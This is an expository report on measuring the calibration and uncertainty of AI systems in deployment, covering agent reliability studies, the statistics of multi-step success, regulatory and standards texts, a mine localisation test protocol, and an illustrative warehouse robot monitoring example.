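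These changes are harder to control than a rotation. One published task asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording mentions both France and Paris, which saves the agent two steps of reasoning. The robustness score divides accuracy after the change by accuracy before it, so it doesn't show whether the agent's confidence falls when its accuracy does.

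### The Princeton reliability evaluation

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and reading files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. Each agent attempted every task five times.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own solution from 0 to 100. The calibration score is one minus the expected calibration error. The discrimination score is the AUROC for separating successes from failures by confidence, but the printed formula gives no credit for ties. If the software follows that formula, an agent that always answers 95 scores 0 instead of the usual 0.5. Agents often repeat round numbers, so a protocol has to specify how to treat ties.

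Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A well-calibrated agent, like model A in the earlier comparison of metrics, may still not help a supervisor choose which tasks to check.

The improvement on τ-bench also calls for some caution. For most models, dropping the tasks with the lowest confidence raised accuracy no more than dropping tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. If an agent fails six of the 26 tasks and its confidence is uninformative, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.14. Repeating the same tasks five times does little to reduce this error.

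The 26 tasks remained from a set of 50 after other researchers found errors in 24, such as wrong answer keys. Calibration looked much better on the remaining tasks, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer appears overconfident when the key is wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues chose self-ratings because ordinary users of the leading models can't see token probabilities. But a rating given after the task comes too late to prevent an error such as a wrong refund.

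### Why 20 steps at 95% do not make 36%

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, and one failed step ruins the task. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%, but the true chance of success could be anything from 0% to 95%. If all the failures fall on the same 5% of tasks, the other 95% succeed. If each of the 20 steps fails on a different 5% of tasks, every task fails. In both cases, a confidence of 95% at every step is perfectly calibrated.

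For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For longer tasks, even the correlation between every pair of steps isn't enough to determine the answer. The correct product is

R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T)

where λₜ is the chance that step t fails given that all earlier steps succeeded. Ordinary step confidence does not measure this conditional chance.

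Lin and colleagues had a small model make 512 attempts at tasks such as finding and moving objects in ALFWorld, a simulated household. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of 20 steps gave an estimate that 49.0% of attempts would have no wrong step, but 62.2% had none. The estimate was too low because errors clustered in the same attempts.

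Overconfidence, by contrast, raises the product. If the agent states 98% at each step when the true probability is 95%, the product after 20 steps is 67% instead of 36%. In a separate experiment with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product.

The formulas also assume that a failed step is final, but real agents can retry a failed search. An agent can also run out of time without making a wrong move.

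### Forecasting success during a task

At every step, an agent can instead estimate its chance of completing the whole task. Lin and colleagues propose checking the calibration of these forecasts separately at different points in a task. In ALFWorld, the forecasts averaged 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten of 50. Most attempts that last that long are going badly, and the agent did not lower its forecasts enough. A simple model that used only the step number gave better forecasts.

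Averaging over all steps can hide such a drift. For a model answering 300 multi-step questions, a single correction fitted to all steps cut the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but hardly changed the overconfidence at late steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (71.7% against 65.7%), but its uncorrected forecasts had about twice the calibration error (0.248 against 0.125).

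Early forecasts may also be poor at identifying which attempts will fail. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five models on three sets of difficult research questions. Stated confidence at the final step separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, no uncertainty signal exceeded 0.60. Agents often switched to a new line of search, on average 8.5 times per attempt on one benchmark, so their early confidence applied to a search they later abandoned. Li and colleagues recommend restarting the task if the final confidence is low. This is reasonable for a web search, but restarting can't reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

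The strong result at the final step may not carry over to other agents. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested methods designed for single answers on four sets of multi-turn tasks with tools, and found them often useful but uneven.

### Live traffic

None of these evaluations uses live traffic. GAIA agents browse the real web but answer fixed questions, τ-bench simulates its customers, and RadLE 2.0 uses a fixed set of cases. The Princeton evaluation compares successive models but does not follow one deployed agent over time. A provider can update a model without changing its name, and an airline that uses it may notice the change only when customers complain. Princeton University's *Key Findings* recommends repeating tests at regular intervals to catch silent degradation.

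The airline could run the same tasks every week to detect such an update, but fixed tasks would not show whether customers had started to ask for different things. To detect that, the airline would have to grade a random sample of real conversations, and automated judges can be unreliable on customers' informal writing. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), informal wording changed about 12% of a Llama judge's verdicts and about 2% of a GPT judge's. A rise in the share of informal messages could therefore change the agent's measured calibration without any change in the agent itself.

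## Official standards and reporting rules

Regulators and standards bodies could settle questions that researchers have left open. Their documents can set three kinds of requirements. A reporting rule specifies what developers must publish, such as a network's calibration error. A test method specifies how to measure that error, including which images to use, how many, and how to bin the results. A pass mark is the result a network must reach before anyone may sell or use it.

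A pass mark can do harm if the test method is poor. Suppose a regulator required an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.05. Model A from the earlier comparison of metrics would pass with an ECE of zero, and model B would fail with 0.074, even though B is far more useful to a radiologist choosing which images to check.

### The ISO/IEC project on uncertainty

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. One of their joint projects, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* (ISO/IEC TS 25223), entered the work programme on 6 August 2024. TS stands for technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects still under development.

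The IEC proposal for the project says that "there is a lack of standardization work that reflects the state of the art". It lists nine related standards, on topics such as neural network robustness and risk management, and notes that none treats uncertainty in detail. The planned document would define terms, introduce the main aspects of uncertainty quantification, describe applications and survey existing approaches. Another clause would contain guidance and requirements, which the proposal justifies by the need for "objectively verifiable criteria". Annexes would add explanations and example uses.

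This outline has no separate clause on test data, metrics or monitoring, but the requirements could still cover them because the scope includes every stage of a system's life. TS 25223 could therefore turn out to be either a test method or mainly a catalogue of techniques.

A joint working group on functional safety is responsible for the project, according to ISO/IEC. Functional safety engineers try to keep faults in control systems from injuring people. They need to know how often a component fails dangerously, which an average calibration error doesn't measure, so the group may well ask for something stricter than the usual research metrics.

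In June 2026, 22 months after registration, ISO/IEC still had the project at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project. Publication is stage 60.

The nearest published text is ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (TS 42119-2, 2025). It applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI, with testers choosing their methods according to the risks. A developer who lists overconfidence after a scanner update as a risk could use it to organize the tests, but would still have to decide how much overconfidence is acceptable. A draft companion part on verification and validation went back to its committee in October 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO and IEC also have a project, TS 25570, on assessing the reliability of AI systems.

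Software quality standards also don't set specific numbers. AI Standards Hub's *Quality evaluation guidelines for AI systems* describes a specification that "does not state exact metrics and threshold" values. ISO/IEC is developing another document, *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*, which will contain a set of quality measures and may close at least part of that gap.

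### What the FDA has asked and issued

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. On 30 September 2025, it asked the public how to evaluate AI devices in clinical use (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The request, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (FDA, 2025), notes that developers test many of these devices mainly on past data or static benchmarks. These methods can provide a baseline, but "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

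The FDA asked which metrics people use, how they define and weight them, and what period counts as real-world use. It also asked what triggers a closer evaluation, how users define a loss of performance, and how they divide the work between experts and automated monitoring. It was most interested in methods already used at scale in clinics. None of its questions mentions calibration or uncertainty estimates.

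FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released in August 2026, does address uncertainty, but it covers devices that generate text or other content, so it wouldn't apply to the hospital's pneumonia classifier. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the discussion paper proposes ten elements for tests before sale. One of them, "calibration, uncertainty, clinical deferral", treats false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. Another covers repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations.

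The paper also describes shadow deployment, in which a device processes real patients' data but the clinicians treating them don't see its output. A hospital could use this to test uncertainty estimates on patients in the order they arrive, without wrong answers affecting anyone's care.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications for manufacturers, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale covers one model version and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

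That is true, but monitoring catches them only after patients have been exposed. In the earlier audit example, the hospital needed 44 days to notice a ten-point fall in coverage. Repeating the original benchmark at intervals, one of the paper's options, would reveal a supplier's unannounced update sooner, but not a change in the patients. The case for lighter testing before sale therefore depends on how quickly monitoring can detect harm, and the FDA would need to set a limit on that delay for lighter testing to be safe.

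Neither the 2025 request nor the 2026 paper is guidance, and even final FDA guidance is usually non-binding. The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. The FDA's separate draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), covers AI devices more generally and recommends what manufacturers should include in their applications. The FDA had put finishing this draft on a lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FDA moved it to the top-priority list for the next 12 months and planned to draft advice on generative AI.

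### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers (the companies that put a system on the market) must state in the instructions how accurate it is and which metrics they used. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

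Article 15 requires developers to report accuracy and meet a standard for it, but sets no numerical threshold. It does not mention calibration, so a developer could declare that a network is right on 91% of test images without disclosing that its average confidence is 99%.

Article 72 requires providers to set up a monitoring system proportionate to the risks. They have to collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's life to check whether it still complies. Much of that data has to come from the organizations using the AI system. The article doesn't specify how many outcomes a provider needs, how soon they must arrive or what to do about patients who never return.

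These duties don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI embedded in products under EU safety law, a category that included many medical devices in the 2024 text, now apply from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives both dates.

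One reason for the delay was the lack of standards. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have standards, common specifications and guidelines before the requirements took effect. The Act leaves technical detail to these documents, so an "appropriate level" of accuracy will mean little in practice until somebody writes them.

### Medical reporting guidelines

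Medicine had reporting rules for prediction models before the current wave of AI. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published by Collins and colleagues in 2024, covers studies that develop or test these models using regression or machine learning. Researchers using it should name the measures and plots they used to evaluate performance, such as calibration, and explain why they chose them. They should also report results with confidence intervals, including results for important subgroups, and describe any recalibration.

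If the hospital's network were well calibrated for adults but overconfident by 20 points for children, a paper that followed the checklist could show this with separate calibration plots, whereas an accuracy figure would not. But the checklist doesn't specify a calibration measure or a pass mark, so a study can report very poor calibration and still comply fully.

TRIPOD+AI applies to studies that have an end date. If a scanner's software is updated in March, for example, the published paper still shows the calibration plot from January. CONSORT-AI, a guideline for clinical trials of AI, covers the reporting of any analysis of performance errors, but these trials also have an end date.

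### Two different kinds of uncertainty in NIST AI 800-3

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report examines how sure an evaluator can be of a model's benchmark score, rather than the uncertainty that a model attaches to an answer.

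They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that might have been in it. Suppose a test has n questions and the model answers each one K times. Let W be the average variance of its results on a single question, and B the variance between questions in its chance of answering correctly. In the simplest case, the squared standard errors are:

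Benchmark accuracy: W / (nK)

Generalized accuracy: B / n + W / (nK)

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of another 100. Its accuracy is 70%, W is 0.17 and B is 0.04.

| Runs per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
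| 100 | 0.3 points | 1.4 points |

More runs eventually remove almost all uncertainty about a model's accuracy on this particular test. They can't reduce the error for similar questions below 1.4 points, because the remaining error depends on which 200 questions the test contains. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and NIST found such pairs.

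NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarizes an evaluation of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It compares simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. The mixed models gave similar accuracy figures with narrower intervals, but they need more assumptions. They also separate variation in answers to the same question from variation between questions. On two reasoning tasks, a set of language models scored about 83% on average. Their answers to each question were more consistent on the table-reading task than on the task of judging logical arguments, but their performance varied more from one question to another.

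Neither standard error measures whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In the example, ten runs per question would give a 95% interval of about 67% to 73% for the model's generalized accuracy. If the model stated 99% confidence in every answer, it would be overconfident by about 29 points. More runs would measure this gap more precisely but would not reduce it.

Testing calibration involves both kinds of uncertainty, because a measured calibration error needs its own error bar. NIST's distinction between accuracy on the test cases and generalized accuracy is useful here, since a hospital wants to know how well calibrated its network is for similar patients, not only for the 5,000 in its archive. But generalized accuracy covers only new cases from the same population as the test cases. If a new scanner changes the images, the true accuracy can fall far outside a correctly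 computed interval.

A draft companion document, AI 800-2, sets out voluntary practices for running automated benchmarks of language models. NIST took comments on it until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed NIST to the university's research on agent reliability, which includes the calibration tests described earlier.

### What the texts leave unspecified

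The table places the main texts by the job they do.

| Text | Status | What to report | How to test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 25223 | registered project | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| TS 42119-2 | published, voluntary | not its main subject | how to choose tests by risk | none for uncertainty |
| FDA discussion paper, 2026 | open questions | not its main subject | ten elements before sale; monitoring options after | criteria set before testing |
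| AI Act, Article 15 | law, not yet applicable | accuracy and its metrics | left to benchmarks and standards | "appropriate", without a number |
| AI Act, Article 72 | law, not yet applicable | a monitoring plan | collect performance data; method open | none |
| TRIPOD+AI | published, voluntary | performance measures such as calibration | left to researchers | none |
| NIST AI 800-3 | published, voluntary | the kind of accuracy and the assumptions | how to compute error bars | none |

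None of the published texts sets a time limit for producing an uncertainty estimate or gives a way to score estimates for patients whose diagnosis never becomes available. They also don't specify which changes in the data a developer must test, or how far calibration may worsen before a hospital must stop using the network.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that NIST held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants complained of missing standards, baselines and thresholds, and of a shortage of reliable labels. One called the measurement of uncertainty in monitoring "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". The participants chose to attend, so their opinions show what practitioners lack but not how common each problem is.

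### Whether to fix the tests now

Without a common test, each manufacturer can choose the measure that suits its product. The maker of model A could advertise its calibration error and the maker of model B its Brier score, and each could truthfully claim to have the better network on that measure. A hospital can't tell from the manufacturers' marketing which model is better, and a regulator that has to apply the words "appropriate level" has the same problem.

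The argument against a fixed test is that it would soon be out of date. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. The recent history of metrics supports this. A committee writing a standard around 2021 would probably have chosen ECE, whose defects several papers now describe, and perhaps the area under the risk-coverage curve, which some of its users proposed to replace in 2024. Companies would then have spent years optimizing the wrong numbers. Workshop participants also raised this danger, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people are under pressure to improve it.

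Uses also differ too much for one set of thresholds, and even a modest pass mark needs careful design. If a rule required 90% of prediction sets in a test to contain the true diagnosis, a network whose true coverage was exactly 90% would fail about half the time. A regulator could instead require good evidence that coverage is above 85%. By the normal approximation, a network with 90% coverage would then need about 280 labelled patients for an 80% chance of passing at the 5% significance level. A small clinic might take months to collect data from that many.

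The World Meteorological Organization's rules fix the quantities and scores used to evaluate weather forecasts but let forecasting centres change their models. A test can therefore remain in use when the methods it evaluates are replaced. It is less certain whether a test can remain in use when its own metrics become outdated.

A reporting rule carries less of this risk. Suppose a standard required each hospital to record every prediction with its uncertainty estimate, the time it arrived, and the outcome or the reason the outcome is unknown. Anyone with access could later apply a better metric to the stored predictions. Privacy law would limit who could see the records, and hospitals would have to pay to store them. But a committee could agree on what to record without first settling which metric is best. To be ready when the first of the postponed AI Act duties apply, the rule would have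 to be finished by December 2027.

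## What an evaluation during deployment would have to measure

The published protocol closest to a test of live use comes from a silver mine and a uranium mine in Germany. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained networks to locate a person underground, where satellite navigation doesn't work. A smartphone records small distortions of the Earth's magnetic field as the person walks, and the network classifies the location from these recordings. There are 40 classes for the uranium mine and 95 for the silver mine, where most classes stand for about 25 metres of gallery walked in one direction.

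### Four stages in two mines

The protocol tests the networks on data that is less and less like the training data. It starts with a random split of one set of recordings, then holds out a phone, then a person as well. Finally, it tests the unchanged networks on recordings made 34 months later. The measure is precision, the share of a network's reports of a location that are correct, averaged over all locations. The table shows results from the silver mine.

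| Stage | New in the test data | Precision from guessing | Precision that 95% of trainings exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | nothing | not used | not used |
| Device | phone | 0.011 | 0.949 |
| Person | phone and person | 0.011 | 0.654 |
| Time | phone model, person and date | 0.024 | 0.392 |

A deployed network comes from a single training run, and another run with the same settings can perform much worse. Platte and colleagues therefore train a configuration many times and take the 5% quantile, the precision that 95% of the runs exceed. A company may install the system only if this value is more than k times the precision of guessing, where k depends on the use. They tried k = 5 and k = 10.

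A reliable verdict needs at least 59 runs. The chance that all 59 results exceed the true 5% quantile is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the worst result is a lower bound on that quantile with 95% confidence. In the silver mine, 59 runs would take about 22 hours on graphics processors.

An average can hide frequent failures. In one configuration, 34 of 77 runs collapsed and predicted the same location every time. The other 43 raised the mean to 0.325, about 31 times the level of guessing, so the configuration easily passes a test of its mean. Its 5% quantile exposes the failures because it is only 0.0003, far below guessing. However, a 5% quantile can miss failures that affect fewer than one run in 20. Another configuration usually reached a precision of about 0.94, but 8 of its 282 runs reached only about 0.70.

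The quantile rule is most useful for systems that retrain themselves with nobody checking the result. A developer who tests a single network before it goes into the phones would notice a collapse immediately, even without the rule.

Random splits greatly overstated the networks' performance. In a comparison of 112 configurations, precision on a random split was typically 0.14 higher than on a new phone and 0.41 higher than with a new person. One cause is that inputs can overlap. If an input consists of 700 successive measurements and the next input starts one measurement later, the two share 99.9% of their data. A random split then puts near-copies of most test inputs into the training set.

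The random split also didn't help in choosing a configuration. Platte and colleagues left out 16 configurations whose input was too poor for the task. Among the other 96, the ranking on a random split barely correlated with the rankings on a new phone or with a new person, although those two rankings largely agreed with each other (0.82).

After 34 months, only 42 of the 95 classes were still accessible, and the networks sometimes predicted one of the other 53. Precision on the 42 doesn't count these errors, so the protocol also caps them at 28% of predictions, half the share that guessing would produce. The cap matters because networks using one kind of magnetic input had ordinary precision, but 41% of their predictions were places nobody could reach.

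The main configuration passed this stage, with a 5% quantile 16.5 times the level of guessing. But passing requires only ten times the level of guessing, which is a precision of 0.24, so a system could pass with about three out of four location reports wrong and be of little use to a rescue team. The result also depends on only two walks through the mine. Resampling the locations gives a 95% range of 0.33 to 0.48 for the main configuration, much wider than the spread between training runs.

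The quantile, like NIST's standard errors for benchmark scores, describes uncertainty about the evaluation and doesn't show whether a network's confidence in a single location is justified. The protocol also has no time budget, and the researchers labelled the later recordings themselves, so no label was late or missing.

### Measurements and the failures they catch

A test for live use has to add what the mine protocol leaves out. Each measurement in the table is included to catch a failure that the others could miss.

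| Measurement | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Coverage by time window and subgroup | intervals that fail after an update, or only for children, while the yearly average looks right |
| Sharpness | intervals so wide that they are always right |
| Error rate among confident answers | a network that is sure and wrong |
| Abstention rate | a system that hands over more cases than staff can check |
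| Share of estimates on time | good estimates that arrive after the decision |
| Delay until a fault is noticed | monitoring that works, but too late to prevent harm |
| Cost of labels | monitoring that the operator can't afford to continue |
| Recovery after an update | a repair that takes weeks or doesn't work |

A company can measure coverage and timeliness in a working product. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how many records in a customer's database fit a written description, and gives a 90% interval for each estimate. The intervals contained the true count 92.0% of the time for customers whose data had not been used in fitting. The system had to answer within five seconds, and 99% of its answers took less than 3.8 seconds.

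The coverage figure comes from 2,119 estimates, but the timing figure comes from a set of 112, so the timing depends on the slowest one or two answers. Neither figure measures how many estimates were both on time and correct. A language model, not a person, determined the "true" count.

The same system shows why calibration has to be measured for the quantity people use. Its probabilities were almost unbiased for individual records, but its counts were about 15% too high in total. Errors can cancel out across many different descriptions and still be all too high or all too low within a single description.

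An evaluation would have to measure confident errors separately because the uncertainty estimate may not reflect them. *TRIM* (2026), on object detection for vehicles, points out that a detector may produce no detection for an object it misses, so there is no confidence to examine. A detector's internal signals can also look normal when it misses a person, so *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) adds signals from a separate vision model. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that ordinary classifiers can also stay confident after concept drift.

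An error rate means little without the abstention rate, because a monitor that rejects every image prevents every error but makes the system useless. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compare monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Some monitors check operating conditions such as the weather, some look for unfamiliar images, and others look for signs of the network's own errors. The same measures can be used for all three types: the safety a monitor adds, the danger that remains and the useful service lost.

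The delay until someone notices a fault can matter more than whether a monitor eventually detects it. In a simulation from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and monitors that work without labels gave no reliable signal. A monitor that used labels reacted several steps late when the labels took a week to arrive. When they took a month, it never raised an alarm, partly because the simulation covered only about 33 days. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) reports that its calibration monitor caught one partial drift in 96.2% of cases, but only after 1,919 observations on average. At 100 patients a day, the hospital in the earlier examples would wait about 19 days.

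To measure this delay without waiting for a real fault, an evaluator can send an altered copy of the live data, such as darkened images, through a copy of the system that has no effect on decisions, and time how long the staff take to notice. Altered data suits this test because the evaluator knows exactly when the alteration began.

Labels cost money, and operators need them for more than one purpose. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) uses a single label budget both to choose a change to a deployed model and to check whether it helped. It also counts recovery time and prediction delay as drawbacks. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) likewise limits the budget for responding to drift, and tracks calibration error with delayed labels. A hospital that used all its new labels to refit a temperature would have none left to check the result independently.

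An evaluation can also measure how well a model's performance recovers after a failure. The kidney-imaging model in *The silent trial* performed no better than chance on new patients, but it reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.91 after its developers corrected for the changes in patients and images. Such results are rare, though. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI models in medical use, found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire them.

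### Running silently on live data

An operator can take most of these measurements before a new system influences anyone, through shadow deployment, which medical researchers call a silent trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends using it to check calibration, subgroups, shift, delay, missing data and how often the model is run on patients it wasn't built for. These checks are close to the list above, but omit how long a fault goes unnoticed and what the labels cost.

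Practice is much less consistent. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 891 articles, found 75 that qualified, and reported that no formal guidelines exist for such trials. Most of the studies reported technical scores such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against the ground truth at the site. *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (Adelaide University, 2026) reports that the university's Project CANAIRI plans to develop a consensus standard for silent trials, and that the project's leader wants the trials to become mandatory.

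Running a new version silently beside the old one finds faults that isolated tests miss. In a case study of updates to robot software, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that isolated tests found 60% of the detected faults and silent running found the other 40%. Unstable retries appeared only under live timing. The percentages depend on which faults the researchers included, but the timing problem would affect any system with a deadline.

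A silent period without incidents can be weak evidence that a monitor works. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent that gave a false alarm on its first silent day because it mistook repeated star ratings for suspicious text. The developers fixed this the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm, under rules they had set in advance. This is good evidence that false alarms had become rare, but it doesn't show that the monitor would catch a real fault, since none occurred.

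The trial also has to last longer than the label delay. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports on a model that listed 100 people as at risk of homelessness within 12 months. The researchers waited the full year and found that 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* reports that silent tests of hospital models that predict when patients will deteriorate lasted between two weeks and ten months. Two weeks would be too short to include a change of season or, in most cases, a software update.

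### A warehouse robot from stress test to live use

*Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026) describes how robots that carry goods through warehouses slow down, stop or take a detour when a person enters their path. Suppose a company wants to replace the person detector on its 40 robots because the current one stops them too often. All numbers in this example are invented.

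The robots run day and night and make 20,000 checks a day, one before each stretch of aisle. The new detector has 100 milliseconds to estimate the probability that someone is within ten metres ahead. It outputs "clear" or "person" if it is confident enough, and otherwise abstains. The robot slows to walking pace if the detector abstains or is late. With each "person" output, the detector also gives a 95% interval for the distance. A separate laser scanner measures distances and triggers the emergency stop.

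The offline stress test uses labelled video from another of the company's warehouses. The training and test videos come from different buildings, cameras and months. Engineers darken copies of the images step by step. About 0.1% of "clear" answers miss a person until brightness falls to a quarter of its normal level. Below that, the rate rises to 2%, so the engineers make the robots slow down whenever the image is that dark. They also time the detector on a robot's own computer.

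For the next 30 days, the new detector runs alongside the old one, which still controls the robots. The new detector outputs "clear" in 18,000 checks a day and abstains in 1,200. Reviewers watch video of every case in which the old detector detected a person and the new one output "clear". This happens about 100 times a day, and in 15 of those cases the new detector missed a person. The reviewers also watch 200 clips a day chosen at random from the other "clear" outputs, and find one miss in all 6,000 clips.

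With the weighting used for random audits, that one miss counts as about 90, because the clips were drawn from 537,000 answers. Adding the 450 misses among the disagreements gives about 540 misses in 540,000 "clear" answers, or 0.1%. The 95% range is 0.08% to 0.18%, and would be wider if many misses happened in the same badly lit corner.

The laser scanner supplies the true distance to every person the detector finds, so engineers can check the intervals without reviewers. Coverage is only 88% on the night shift, although the overall figure of 94% looks acceptable. Engineers fit the night intervals separately, which restores their coverage but increases their average width from 0.8 to 1.3 metres. Silent running can't show how people will behave around robots that stop less often, so some of the risk can be measured only in live use.

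In live use, the new detector controls the robots, and the old one runs alongside it without controlling them. Reviewers still check every clip on which the two disagree, but they check only 100 random clips a day. At 6 a.m. on day 20, the manufacturer updates the camera's software, which changes the contrast of the images in a way the stress test did not cover. Misses rise from 18 to 90 a day, while the abstention rate rises only from 6% to 7%.

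The reviewers finish the first day's clips at 10 a.m. the next day. They have found 75 misses among the disagreements instead of the usual 15. In the 28 hours since the update, the detector has missed a person about 105 times instead of 21. The shift manager makes all robots slow down at every aisle, and engineers restore the old camera software six hours later.

If the update had affected both detectors in the same way, disagreements would not have increased. The only warning would then have come from the random clips, which would have contained a miss about every two days instead of every two months.

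The company's one-page report covers the first 30 days of live use. For every monitored condition, it includes a signal, a threshold, a required response with a deadline, and someone responsible for it, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends.

| Measurement | Limit fixed in advance | Result | Response if the limit is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% distance intervals, worst week | at least 93%, day and night | day 94%, night 93% | engineers refit within two days |
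| Average interval width | at most 1.5 m | day 0.8 m, night 1.3 m | engineers review within a week |
| Misses among "clear" answers, whole month | upper 95% limit of 0.2% | 0.10%, upper limit 0.196% | shift manager slows all robots at once |
| Misses among "clear" answers, worst day | at most 0.3% | **at least 0.42%** | shift manager slows all robots at once |
| Abstentions | at most 8% | 6%, 7% after the update | engineers review within a week |
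| Estimates within 100 ms | 99% overall, 95% in the busiest hour | 99.2%, 96.5% | engineers reduce the computing load within two days |
| Time until a fault is noticed | at most 24 hours | **28 hours** | safety officer changes the review schedule within a week |
| Reviewers' time | at most 120 hours | 101 hours | safety officer revises the budget within a month |
| Time from noticing a fault to repair | at most 12 hours | 6 hours | safety officer returns control to the old detector |

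The monthly miss rate stays within its limit despite the faulty update, and the problem is visible only in the results for the worst day. Because two limits were broken, the safety officer has reviewers work twice a day. The company also decides to try future camera updates on two robots first.

### Whether one standard could cover different uses

One standard could specify what operators record and how they calculate the eight measurements, but each field should set its own limits. The warehouse can tolerate a day's delay in noticing a fault because it has laser scanners, while a hospital that sends patients home based on a scan may have no such protection.

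Critics can object that uses differ too much even for shared measurements. The benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues starts from the premise that different tasks may need different uncertainty estimates, and Rao and colleagues found that effective monitoring depends heavily on the use. But common definitions could address a complaint from one of Rao and colleagues' workshop participants, who said that every use calculates its metrics differently, which prevents people from building shared monitoring tools.

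All fields could share the earlier reporting rule, which is to log every prediction with its timing and outcome. Each field would add its own details, as in these examples.

| Addition | Hospital scanner | Warehouse robot | Airline chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time budget | two seconds | 100 milliseconds | a few seconds |
| Source of outcomes | laboratory tests, second readings | laser scanner, video review | graded random sample of conversations |
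| Subgroups | age, scanner | shift, building | language, type of request |
| Most harmful confident error | missed pneumonia | missed person | wrong refund |

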